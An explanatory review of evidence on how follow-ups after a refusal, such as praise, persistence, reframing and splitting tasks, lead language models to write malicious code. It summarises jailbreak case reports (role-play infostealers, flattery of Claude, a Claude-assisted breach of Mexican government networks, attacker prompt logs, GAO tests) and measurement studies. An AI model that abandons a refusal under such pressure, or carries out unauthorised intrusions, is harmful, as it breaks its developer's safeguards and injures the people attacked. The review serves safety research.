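# Encouragement and persistence after a refusal: the evidence on getting language models to write harmful code

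## How a follow-up after a refusal differs from a single prompt

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. These models also write computer code, and their developers train them to decline certain requests, including requests for malicious software. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request, for safety or other reasons. The user can then repeat the request, offer praise, give a reason or ask for something smaller. In some cases the model then writes the code it declined to write a few messages earlier, an outcome called refusal circumvention.

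A follow-up after a refusal overlaps with the broader category of jailbreaks, which are inputs that lead a model to produce content its developer trained it to withhold. A single-shot jailbreak works in one message with no earlier conversation, while a multi-turn jailbreak depends on several turns, each made up of a user message and the model's reply. Many multi-turn jailbreaks are designed to avoid provoking a refusal, so a high success rate for them does not show that models abandon refusals they have already given.

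### How models learn to refuse

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from very large collections of writing. It learns to refuse later, during post-training, according to *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024). In post-training, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and answers, and then on judgements about which of several answers is better. Some of the pairs contain a refusal, and the model generalises from them to new requests.

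*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's version. Each safety-related training prompt belongs to a category, and each category has a written specification for acceptable answers. The developers attach the specification to the prompt, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. The developers then remove the specification and use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to reason from the specification without seeing it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model generates answers, a scoring model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

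OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning models with a reward that depended on whether they correctly complied or refused. With GPT-5 the company changed the reward to *r = h × s*, where *h* is the helpfulness of the answer and *s* its safety, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness, and a refusal with a useful alternative scores higher. In a controlled comparison on prompts from ChatGPT traffic, Yuan and colleagues found that this "safe-completion" training produced safer answers to ambiguous requests and about the same level of safety on openly malicious ones. The training also complicates the study of follow-ups, because the model may first give a general answer and withhold the detail. A user who then asks for the detail is following up on a partial refusal, which a simple search for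 "I can't" would miss.

The rules behind such training are partly public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and the *Model Spec* (2025) itself includes a red line against using OpenAI's models to help create cyber weapons. Anthropic's corresponding document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail the values intended for its model Claude and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic lists hard constraints and asks Claude to use nuanced judgement about everything else. Most disputed coding requests are left to that judgement, and the circumstances a user states can properly change the answer.

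Training gives the model a tendency to refuse given certain input, but neither training stage guarantees a refusal. In a conversation, each message adds to the input, so the model's tendency to refuse can change.

### What goes into each reply

Von Recum and colleagues define an AI assistant as a function that takes a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and an ordered sequence of messages, each with a label for its role, and returns one new message. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the same idea for a conversation, leaving the system prompt implicit:

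*r<sub>t</sub> = M(q<sub>t</sub> | H<sub>t−1</sub>)*

Here *q<sub>t</sub>* is the user's message at turn *t*, *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reply of the model *M*, and *H<sub>t−1</sub>* is the history of all earlier messages and replies. The history is empty at the first turn. If the model refuses, it generates its second reply from the original request, the refusal, and the user's new message.

The model's parameters are the same at both turns. Its only record of having refused is the text of the refusal, which is now part of the input along with the user's reply. The formula does not determine how that text affects the next response. The earlier refusal might make another one more likely, or the user's reply might outweigh it.

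Commercial services often add safeguards around the model, and these can act when the model does not. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent harmful prompts to 16 models for *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, about 2% of the requests returned a safety-filter error instead of a reply from the model. A difference between a commercial chatbot's responses to a first prompt and a follow-up may therefore come from the filter as well as the model.

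### Four kinds of follow-up

Suppose a user asks for a script that renames every photograph in a folder, and the model declines because a mistake could overwrite files. The user can proceed in several ways.

| Kind | Definition | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Praise, reassurance or talk of progress that adds no new information to the request | The user writes that the explanation was excellent and that the work is nearly finished. |
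| Persistence | Continuing to ask after a refusal, in the same or different words | The user asks for the renaming script again. |
| Reframing | Changing the stated purpose or setting of a request, for example by presenting it as fiction or authorised testing | The user explains that the script is for a programming class and will run only on copies. |
| Decomposition | Splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless | The user asks for code that lists the files, then for code that makes up a new name, then for a loop. (In this example the whole task is harmless too.) |

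A well-behaved model should respond differently to different kinds of follow-up. Praise and a repeat of the same request add no information about the photographs, so a refusal that was right the first time is still right. The remark about the programming class bears directly on the objection, and a model that ignored it would be unhelpful, but the model cannot check whether it is true. Decomposition changes the request itself, and it may be right to help with each piece even when the model should refuse the whole.

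In practice, praise, a new purpose, a smaller task and a repeated request seldom occur separately. In one sentence, a user might say that the answer so far is great, mention that the script is only for a class, and ask again for just the loop. The automated attacks that researchers build also mix these elements. Zhang and colleagues describe early turns that set up a benign context and a cooperative tone before the harmful objective becomes explicit. If the model complies at the end of such a conversation, a reader can't tell from the transcript which element mattered, or whether any of them did. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. To isolate the effect of encouragement, an experiment has to add the kind words and keep everything else the same.

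### Comparison with a single-shot jailbreak

In a single-shot jailbreak, the user writes everything the model conditions on except the system prompt. In a follow-up, the model also conditions on text it wrote itself. That difference disappears in some automated tests because the attacking program can respond to a refusal by rolling the conversation back to an earlier turn, an option in Zhang and colleagues' framework. The rollback removes the refusal from the history, so the program's next attempt is closer to sending a fresh prompt than to persuading a model that has already refused.

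Someone who has just been refused may also have the model's objection in writing, whereas someone composing a single-shot jailbreak has to guess it. Li and colleagues put 200 harmful prompts to each of the 16 models and found that 77% of the 3,200 replies did not comply. Of those refusals, 70% cited harm, illegality or some other ethical ground, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules and 1% claimed inability. Just over half offered to help with something else, and 39% supplied an alternative. Older models gave reasons less often, and 92% of GPT-4o's refusals came without one. Li and colleagues suggest that the stated reason may affect whether users change course, lose trust or simply rephrase, but this is conjecture because they studied only the models' replies.

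A follow-up also differs from a single prompt in where the harmful request appears. A single-shot jailbreak may disguise its purpose, but the whole request is in one message, where a filter might detect it. Over several turns, the purpose can be spread across messages so that none looks harmful, and *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that prompts which appear benign alone can succeed as part of a longer dialogue. When a follow-up comes after a refusal, the user has often already stated the harmful request openly, which is why the model refused. The follow-up itself may say no more than "please go on", so a safeguard would have to examine the earlier messages to find the request.

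The remaining difference is how attempts are counted. A single prompt gives the model one chance to comply, while a conversation in which it refuses four times and then complies gives it five. Researchers commonly record that whole conversation as one success.

### Why code is a hard case

A program that tests a login page for weak passwords is useful to the company that owns the page, to a teacher showing why weak passwords fail, and to a thief. The code can be identical in all three cases. They differ in the user's purpose and in whether the user has permission to test the page, and the model has only the user's account of both.

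Yuan and colleagues say that a yes-or-no refusal boundary works badly in cybersecurity and biology, because a request there can be safe to answer in outline but dangerous to answer in full. They concede that intent is partly a matter of opinion, and give the example of a request to exploit a buffer overflow, a common memory error. Under their revised policy, the model should consider whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, but if the user announces a wish to do damage, it should refuse even general information that it could otherwise give. A user can therefore change the correct answer by stating a different purpose. Answering in outline also suits code less well than most subjects, because programmers generally want code that runs.

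*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much wording matters in single prompts, without any conversation. The researchers took 115 tasks from seven areas of harm, including breaking into computer systems, and wrote each as a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious request, keeping difficulty and level of detail as constant as they could. They then had a model paraphrase each ambiguous request four times. Across 20 models, safety on the ambiguous requests was unstable, with small changes in wording moving answers between safe and unsafe. Answers that stayed general were still often unsafe, and models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that one concretely. Models were less consistently safe when asked for explanations or troubleshooting than when asked for plans and procedures. This is a problem for programming help, much of which involves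 finding out why something fails.

These are single prompts, judged by another language model, and most have nothing to do with software. They are still relevant to persistence because when a user repeats an ambiguous request in different words, the new wording alone may change the outcome.

One response is to look for evidence of intent outside the conversation. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was expanding Daybreak, a programme for vetted cybersecurity users, part of which gives access to general-purpose models with the system-level cyber guardrails removed. The recommended uses include analysing malware, reviewing code for security and finding vulnerabilities. Vetting provides evidence of intent that the text of a request lacks, but only for users who apply and pass.

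People with legitimate requests may encounter over-refusal, in which a model declines a request because it resembles a harmful one. A security analyst refused for this reason has good reason to ask again, and if the model then complies, its second answer is the right one. Compliance after a refusal is a safety failure only if the model should have kept refusing.

### Refusals over ability or size

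Models sometimes refuse for reasons other than harm. Von Recum and colleagues sort refusals into 16 categories under two groups, those where the model should not comply and those where it cannot. The "should not" group includes legal compliance, privacy and dangerous information. The "cannot" group includes missing skills, requests built on a false premise, and missing information, as when a user asks the model to fix an error without supplying the program. A refusal can belong to both groups.

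A model may decline many programming requests, wholly or partly, because of their size. Asked for a complete application, it may respond that the job is too large for one reply and offer a sketch. Encouraging the model and splitting the job into parts are then ordinary ways to get the work done. A user who praises the sketch and asks for the next module has bypassed no safeguard, even though the transcript follows the same sequence as a jailbreak: a refusal, some praise, then the code. With malicious software, it can be hard to tell a refusal over size from a refusal over safety, since a model may withhold a working program on safety grounds while its reply discusses the program's complexity.

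Some evidence suggests that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety are related inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activations of six fairly small models, three as released and three with extra refusal training, on 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set had one prompt asking for something the model could not know, one asking for something unsafe, and two near-identical controls that deserved a normal answer. The shift from answering to refusing pointed in much the same direction for both kinds of refusal, with a peak similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety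 refusals, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that the models first commit to refusing and determine the reason in later layers. They did not study follow-ups or refusals over the size of a task, so it is unknown whether encouragement acts on something the two kinds share.

For plainly harmful requests, the confusion should be rare, because only 1% of the refusals Li and colleagues collected gave inability as the reason. They also warn that some replies declare a refusal and then supply the requested material, so they classified each reply by what it provided.

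### Attack success rate

Studies of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with within a stated number of attempts, according to a stated judge. The judge is the person, list of key phrases or other language model used to decide whether a reply counts as compliance.

Researchers calculate success rates in different ways. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes the rate as typically a share of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that published figures generally give the share of goals achieved, however many attempts each goal took. If a tester sends ten requests five times each and succeeds once on each of five requests, the same results give a rate of 50% by goals and 10% by attempts.

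Allowing many attempts can make a plain request appear nearly as effective as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study and gave them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, drawing 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output highly random. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 50 replies succeeded, the success rate was 0.83. The earlier study had reported 0.31 for a single reply to the same requests and 0.88 for its best jailbreak. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the gap between the plain request and the best jailbreak closed without any persuasion.

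Judges introduce errors of their own. If *α* is the true rate of success, the rate that a study should expect to measure is

*TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)*

where *TPR* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *FPR* the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both yield half the time, assessed by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge's mistakes run in different directions for the two systems. The choice of requests matters too. Among ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities in the earlier study, they found one that clearly broke the relevant policy.

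Success rates in multi-turn tests can depend heavily on how many attempts are allowed and how success is judged. Zhang and colleagues ran five published methods on 159 harmful requests, first with the original papers' settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, and then with at most ten exchanges and no restarts. Against GPT-4o, one method's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8%. Another scored 86.8% by its own judge and 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Applying both restrictions could also reverse a ranking. One method fell from 92.5% to 44.7%, while another fell from 74.2% to 67.3% and overtook it.

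## Case reports from security researchers and from real attacks

Security companies, journalists and model developers have published case reports describing what one person obtained from a particular chatbot, or what an attacker typed, according to records found later. Academic tests instead count how many of a fixed list of requests succeed. The people in the case reports usually wanted a working result and chose how to respond when a model refused. In two of the best-known cases, the published accounts contain no refusal to write the code. In most of the others, the user got further by changing the stated purpose, the instructions or the model than by offering praise.

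### The Cato Networks experiment

In March 2025 the network security company Cato Networks announced that one of its researchers, Vitaly Simonovich, had obtained an infostealer, malware that collects login details, from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek (*The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor*, 2025). The program targeted passwords saved in Google's Chrome browser. Simonovich had never written malware before, and he worked in a controlled test environment. According to SecurityWeek, he gave the model no information on how to extract or decrypt the passwords, so the technical knowledge came from the model.

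Simonovich used an extended role-play that the company calls "Immersive World". He described a fictional world in which writing malware is a respectable craft, gave each chatbot a part with tasks and challenges, and stayed within the story while the program was being written. IT Brew's *Want to hack an LLM?* (2025) describes him as neither a natural coder nor a natural storyteller, and he had a chatbot draft the setting. He also gave the model continuous feedback. SecurityWeek quotes the company comparing the process to ordinary software development, in which people work with machines and offer suggestions and guidance.

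The story is reframing, since it changes the setting of the request. The feedback is harder to classify because praise for the model's work is encouragement, but a report that the program crashed on the third line is information needed to finish any program. Praise during debugging also comes after the model has agreed to write the code and has written most of it. Cato Networks mentions no refusal in its announcement, so the case does not show encouragement reversing one. Simonovich credited the framing, telling IT Brew that a user has only to "find a way to frame what you're asking in the right way".

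Even that explanation is untested. The announcement doesn't describe a run in which the researcher asked for the same program in plain words, or told the same story but replied to each draft only with error messages, so the models might have written the code anyway.

OpenAI maintained that the code was not "inherently malicious". A program that reads a browser's saved passwords could also help someone move their own passwords to a new computer, or help a company check what a thief could take from its laptops. If ChatGPT would write such a program for anyone who asked, the fictional world did not bypass any safeguard. Etay Maor, chief security strategist at Cato Networks, said that the chatbots' guardrails should have blocked the technique. The two companies disagree about whether the output was forbidden, so it is unclear whether the experiment was a jailbreak. SC Media reports that Cato's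 researchers contacted DeepSeek, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that only Microsoft and OpenAI acknowledged receipt.

Accounts of how often the technique worked also differ. The company's announcement names only the three successes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers* reports that Simonovich succeeded with "all four GenAI tools tested", which may count two versions of one product separately. Simonovich told IT Brew that the approach had failed against Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, so by his account it worked on three of five services. Those failures suggest that the outcome depended on the model as well as on the user's storytelling.

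### Mindgard's conversation with Claude

Praise plays a much larger part in a case that Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, made public in May 2026. Hart (2026) reported it for The Verge in *Researchers gaslit Claude into giving instructions to build explosives*. Mindgard's researchers held a conversation of roughly 25 turns with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had replaced as its default model by the time of the report. They say it eventually offered erotica, guidance on harassing someone online, malicious code and instructions for building explosives. Punto Informatico's *Claude spiega come costruire esplosivi* dates the test to 6 February and identifies the code as a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types.

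Mindgard attributes the result to an atmosphere of reverence. Its researchers flattered the model, claimed to be curious about its hidden abilities and made it doubt its own account of its limits, partly by making false claims about what appeared on their screen. They say they used no forbidden terms and never asked for illegal content, and that the model volunteered the dangerous material. Claude displays some of its reasoning in a separate panel, and Hart reports that the text there showed signs of self-doubt and humility about whether filters were altering its replies. This offers some support for Mindgard's explanation, though a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced its answer.

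If the account is right, this is stronger evidence about flattery than anything in the Cato experiment, because there was no fictional world or stated purpose to explain the compliance. The researchers still didn't get around a refusal, because they never asked for the code and so Claude never declined to write it. The nearest equivalent came at the beginning, when they asked whether Claude had a list of banned words. Claude denied having one, then produced such terms after the researchers challenged the denial. It gave way on a statement of fact, and the dispute came before most of the praise.

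The praise counts as encouragement, but the false claims about missing replies do not, because they gave the model a practical reason to try again. Mindgard used both in the same conversation, along with the doubt it had created, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Hart does not say how many other conversations the researchers attempted. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said that other chatbots are equally vulnerable to this kind of social attack, but that his team focused on Claude because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. The article gives no results for other chatbots.

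Anthropic did not immediately respond to The Verge. Garraghan said that when Mindgard reported the findings in mid-April, Anthropic's user safety team sent a form reply about a banned account. Mindgard pointed out the mistake and asked for the report to reach the right team, but Hart wrote that Mindgard had heard nothing more by the morning of publication. So no one outside Mindgard has confirmed the result, and Mindgard's business depends on customers believing that such weaknesses exist.

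### The intrusions into Mexican government systems

Unlike the two demonstrations, a series of real attacks includes a recorded objection followed by compliance. *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data*, a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, reports the findings of Gambit Security, an Israeli company. Gambit's researchers found publicly available evidence, including long conversations with Claude, while looking online for traces of current attacks. An unknown person had used the chatbot for about a month, starting in December 2025, to break into Mexican government networks.

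The attacker wrote in Spanish, asked Claude to act as an elite hacker, and claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay to outsiders who find flaws in their systems. Claude warned the attacker about malicious intent early in the conversation. It objected most clearly when the attacker asked for a penetration test (an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses) of the federal tax authority and added an instruction to delete logs and command history. Claude answered that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions" and that an honest tester would need to document them.

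According to Gambit, the attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook on how to proceed. Claude complied and went on to execute thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic's representative said the attacker probed Claude continuously until one attempt bypassed its guardrails. Neither account mentions praise, and the two are compatible, because a person can make many attempts and succeed only after changing the approach.

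The change of approach is closest to reframing, but the public account lacks two details that would affect this interpretation. Claude's objection had identified the exact instruction that looked suspicious, so the attacker knew what to remove or disguise, and it is unclear whether the playbook still told Claude to delete the logs. It is also unclear whether the attacker pasted the playbook into the same conversation or a new one. A new conversation would not have contained Claude's warning, so the playbook would have been a single-shot jailbreak written by someone who had learned from an earlier refusal.

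Anthropic's representative acknowledged that Claude also kept refusing some requests after the campaign was under way, so the jailbreak did not make the model permanently compliant. An attacker who needs thousands of actions can tolerate occasional refusals if most requests go through or another tool can handle the rest. Gambit said that when Claude ran into problems, the attacker asked ChatGPT how to move through the networks, which credentials were needed and how likely detection was. OpenAI said that it had identified the attempts and that its tools had refused to comply. The Los Angeles Times prints both statements without resolving the difference. Some of the questions may have been general enough for ChatGPT to answer without treating them as part of an attack, but that is a guess.

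The scale of the theft is also disputed. Gambit reported 150 gigabytes of stolen data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so the records cannot each belong to a different living taxpayer. The company listed eight victims: the tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. The tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said the attack had affected only federal networks. Monterrey's utility reported no intrusions in the second half of 2025, but the campaign began in December and lasted about a month, so that period covers only its first weeks. The other state governments and the civil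 registry did not respond. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at public institutions, but did not make clear whether these were the same ones.

Gambit had a commercial reason to seek attention, since it published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding and launched publicly. But its account of the conversation is better supported than its account of the damage. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and conceded, against its own interest, that its model had complied. Both companies therefore confirm the sequence of warning, renewed attempts and compliance, while several of the alleged victims deny that the attacker got in.

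### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

Programs that use AI to write software often save a record of what the user typed. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco, draws on a collection of these logs that attackers had left exposed. Several of the logs include the model's objections and what the attacker did about them, so Talos' analysts can see more than an outside observer of a single attack could.

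Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection. Its analysts found that a plain claim to have permission was usually enough, and they saw no elaborate encoding or technical trickery. Attackers said that they owned the equipment, that the task was part of a bug bounty, or that it was a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition to break into systems built for that purpose. Many of these claims came with the original request, and the model complied without first refusing. The logs in which the model objected are more informative.

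The operator of a bulk email business used an AI assistant as his main developer. He planned to email tens of millions of old addresses to learn which ones still worked, and he asked the assistant whether this was legal. The assistant distinguished cleaning a company's own mailing list from writing to people who had never signed up, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When he challenged this on legal grounds, the assistant conceded his general point about the law but kept its main objection, that the messages implied a relationship with people who had no account. He then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his own service. The assistant reversed its position completely, declared that "the ethical question evaporates", and supplied an innocent explanation for the names of the datasets that he had not offered.

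The assistant objected to a plan rather than refusing to write code, but this case comes closer to a comparison than most case reports do. The same person made two arguments in turn to the same assistant about the same plan, and only the factual claim about the addresses changed the answer. If the claim had been true, the assistant would have been right to reconsider. Cisco Talos found that the operator had elsewhere described the lists as separate outside audiences, which contradicted the claim. The service also had a documented history, from 2009 to 2011, of taking contacts from its users' address books and inviting people who had never signed up. The order of the arguments may have mattered too, since the assistant had already made some concessions before it heard the claim.

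A similar claim failed for another operator. He was building a tool for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic from many machines at once. He first said he wanted to test the defences of his own home network. The model asked about the targets, accepted the explanation and wrote the basic tool. Later messages showed that nearly 2,000 Android televisions were connecting to it, and the model began to object. He insisted repeatedly that they were his own virtual machines (simulated computers) and that the addresses were there only to imitate real traffic. The model kept objecting for the rest of a long exchange.

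The operator's persistence failed, even though the same kind of story had worked at the beginning. The conversation history now contained evidence against the story, and repeating it did nothing to outweigh that evidence. Cisco Talos emphasises that the model's objections came too late, because the operator already had working code. The objections still hindered him, because he understood little of the program and had to try to persuade the model again each time he needed a fault fixed.

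Repetition sometimes worked for a third user, apparently a novice hoping to earn money from bug bounties, who asked an assistant to look for flaws in companies' systems. The assistant often demanded proof of permission and told the user that testing without it would be unlawful. The user gave little technical direction, appealed to the assistant to be creative and try harder, and insisted on demonstrations that the flaws were serious. At times, the assistant continued after the user merely restated that the work was for a bug bounty. The user had already given that purpose, so this is the closest example in the logs to a follow-up overcoming an objection without adding information. The evidence is ambiguous because Cisco Talos gives no count of how often the restatement worked or failed, and some of the requests may have been legitimate.

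Other attackers gave up on the model that refused them. A Spanish-speaking operator looking for weaknesses in small applications that run inside Telegram spent a long time trying to convince a model that kept objecting. He then switched to an uncensored model, one without the usual training to refuse, which did the work quickly. In one intrusion that followed, his automated agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. An attack success rate would count the first model's refusals as a complete defence because it never complied, but they did not make the applications' users any safer.

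Models also gave different answers to the same person in separate sessions. A Portuguese-speaking operator, who may have been doing some legitimate testing, left records of 64 sessions. In one, the assistant declined to run someone else's attack program against a live website and asked for written authorisation. It also declined a request involving a form it recognised as designed to steal employees' login details. Elsewhere, the assistant helped with active attacks on passwords after the operator briefly claimed to own the site or server. The assistant sometimes required little evidence of permission, but these were different tasks in different conversations, so they do not show that the claim of ownership overturned the earlier refusals.

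Despite the Talos report's title, its analysts describe a user frequently encouraging the assistant in only one case. A Chinese-speaking operator held two unusually long sessions in which the assistant performed more than 4,200 actions against live AI and video-streaming services, while he called the work a capture-the-flag exercise. The streaming services included surveillance cameras, so access meant watching real people without permission. Cisco Talos mentions no refusal in these sessions. The user may have been encouraging an assistant that was already working, as people do with legitimate projects, and his false claim that the work was an exercise is an obvious alternative explanation for its cooperation.

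Some attackers set up their work to avoid refusals from the start. A Russian-speaking fraudster stored a claim of authorisation in the assistant's long-term memory, where it applied to every later session. The operators of an attack system called Hephaestus divided their campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents and preferred neutral wording to openly aggressive terms. This was decomposition on a large scale, and no agent had the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected to any of it. A study of how users follow up after refusals would miss users like these.

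The logs come from attackers who carelessly left them behind, and Cisco sells products that defend against such attackers. Cisco Talos does not say how many conversations it examined or in how many a model refused. Its judgement that guardrails accomplished little is therefore an impression from selected cases, and in some of those the model kept refusing while the attacker found another way.

### Government testers who kept asking

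The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes for Congress and sells no security products. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as members of the public and tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They asked for help with physical attacks rather than malicious code, but they recorded refusals first and then continued. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four services applied safeguards, including refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts. The investigators still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing.

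GAO randomly assigned two of the services to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to one involving an attack on the electricity grid. Both services in the explosives scenario initially refused but "eventually generated the requested information", according to GAO, as quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. One service in the grid scenario declined to give details about obtaining materials but later provided them. GAO withheld its prompts and methods and did not say which service gave which answer.

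Markus Brinsa, who runs a consulting company, gives some detail about the follow-ups in a commentary, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026). He writes that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from government, non-profit and academic sources, and that these failed on all four services. They then improvised, basing each follow-up on the system's last answer and using what GAO called common techniques for bypassing safeguards. This is good evidence that an initial refusal was not final, but poor evidence about encouragement, because readers cannot tell from the public account whether the investigators praised the models, invented a purpose or broke the request into parts.

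The rule for ending each test also affects the result, because it gave each service many chances to fail. The investigators would stop once a service produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the tests and judged that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy, as Brinsa notes. GAO counted ChatGPT among the services that had supplied usable information. Both findings can be accurate, since OpenAI graded individual replies and GAO judged what a person could assemble from the whole exchange.

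The investigators also combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, and consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander, to judge whether the plans were realistic. MeriTalk reports that GAO accepted several of Anthropic's reservations, agreeing that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the services.

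### Providers' threat reports

The companies that run the models can see every conversation an account has held, so they are best placed to describe what attackers do after a refusal. However, their public reports mostly cover the attackers' identity, targets and tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, which attacked Ukrainian and European governments and defence organisations. The report describes how the group used AI to find targets, build phishing sites, maintain access and sort stolen data. It does not mention Claude refusing any of the group's requests, but Anthropic may have left refusals out, so it is unclear whether the group met many or none.

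The group's way of working suggests that encouragement has a limited role in automated attacks, where there may be nobody to praise the model or argue with it at each step. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt the program until the product no longer detected it, and the human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instruction files that directed the work. In most of the cyber operations in the report, Anthropic found that AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated it, often through several agents working together. An operator can still prepare instructions that anticipate refusals, and an automated program can repeat a failed request, but both are very different from a person encouraging the model in a chat.

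OpenAI's reports contain at least one clear refusal, though it concerned propaganda rather than code. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, which it declined to do. The account remained in use for related work, and the same person also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. A model may treat editing a document about a campaign as ordinary clerical help, even if it would refuse to plan the campaign.

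Providers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. It has also examined a larger group of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, which it identified through automated safeguards and its own investigations. This group still leaves out anyone whose requests looked harmless enough to escape notice. Because nobody knows how many attackers went undetected, it cannot be used to calculate the proportion who succeed.

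Case reports also tend to leave out failed attempts, which matter just as much for judging persistence. If someone asks for malware, is refused and gives up, investigators have no stolen data to trace and security companies have no surprising transcript to publish. Researchers seldom announce that flattering a chatbot didn't work, and Simonovich's two failures became public only because he mentioned them to a reporter. Estimating how often a refusal ends an attempt requires conversations collected regardless of outcome, such as the logs of ordinary ChatGPT users.

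## What users did after ChatGPT refused to write code

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations between volunteers and the models behind ChatGPT. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it between April 2023 and May 2024 by running two free chatbots, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let the researchers record and publish what they typed. About 41% of the conversations have more than one turn, and 6.7% of a sample of English ones were about coding.

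In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) used WildChat mainly to look for security flaws in code written by ChatGPT. They also counted how often code followed a refusal, and found 112 cases among 1,859 conversations, about 6%. This is the closest thing to a measure of how often users get around refusals in ordinary use, but it is unclear exactly what the figure represents.

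### How the researchers counted refusals

The study started with 82,843 conversations in which ChatGPT had produced a block of code, about three-quarters of them with versions of GPT-3.5. To find refusals, the researchers wrote a program that searched replies for typical phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot", and mentions of illegality, malware, policy or security, and sorted each refusal by the phrase it matched.

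Four of the six categories were small enough for two researchers to read every conversation. In the two largest, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini first summarised the conversations and picked out those in which ChatGPT seemed to refuse and later write code. It selected 99 of the 1,085 "cannot" refusals and 29 of the 533 apologies. The researchers read only those, and confirmed 26 of the 99 and 25 of the 29.

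| Phrase matched | Conversations with a refusal | Code followed | Rate | Who read the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot" | 1,085 | 26 | 2.4% | Model first, then two researchers |
| Apology | 533 | 25 | 4.7% | Model first, then two researchers |
| Illegality | 152 | 40 | 26.3% | Two researchers |
| Security | 41 | 0 | 0% | Two researchers |
| Malware | 34 | 7 | 20.6% | Two researchers |
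| Policy | 14 | 14 | 100% | Two researchers |
| Total | 1,859 | 112 | 6.0% | |

The rates run from 0% for refusals citing security to 100% for those citing policy. With only 14 conversations, which may come from fewer than 14 people, this is weak evidence of a real difference between kinds of refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that WildChat users often pasted in jailbreak prompts from the internet and used them repeatedly. The most common one appears 3,903 times, from 211 users. One or two such users could account for most of the policy category.

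The categories also overlap. A reply such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with malware" matches three of the patterns, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't explain which category they put it in. They may have counted some conversations twice, or the category may have depended on the order in which the program checked its patterns.

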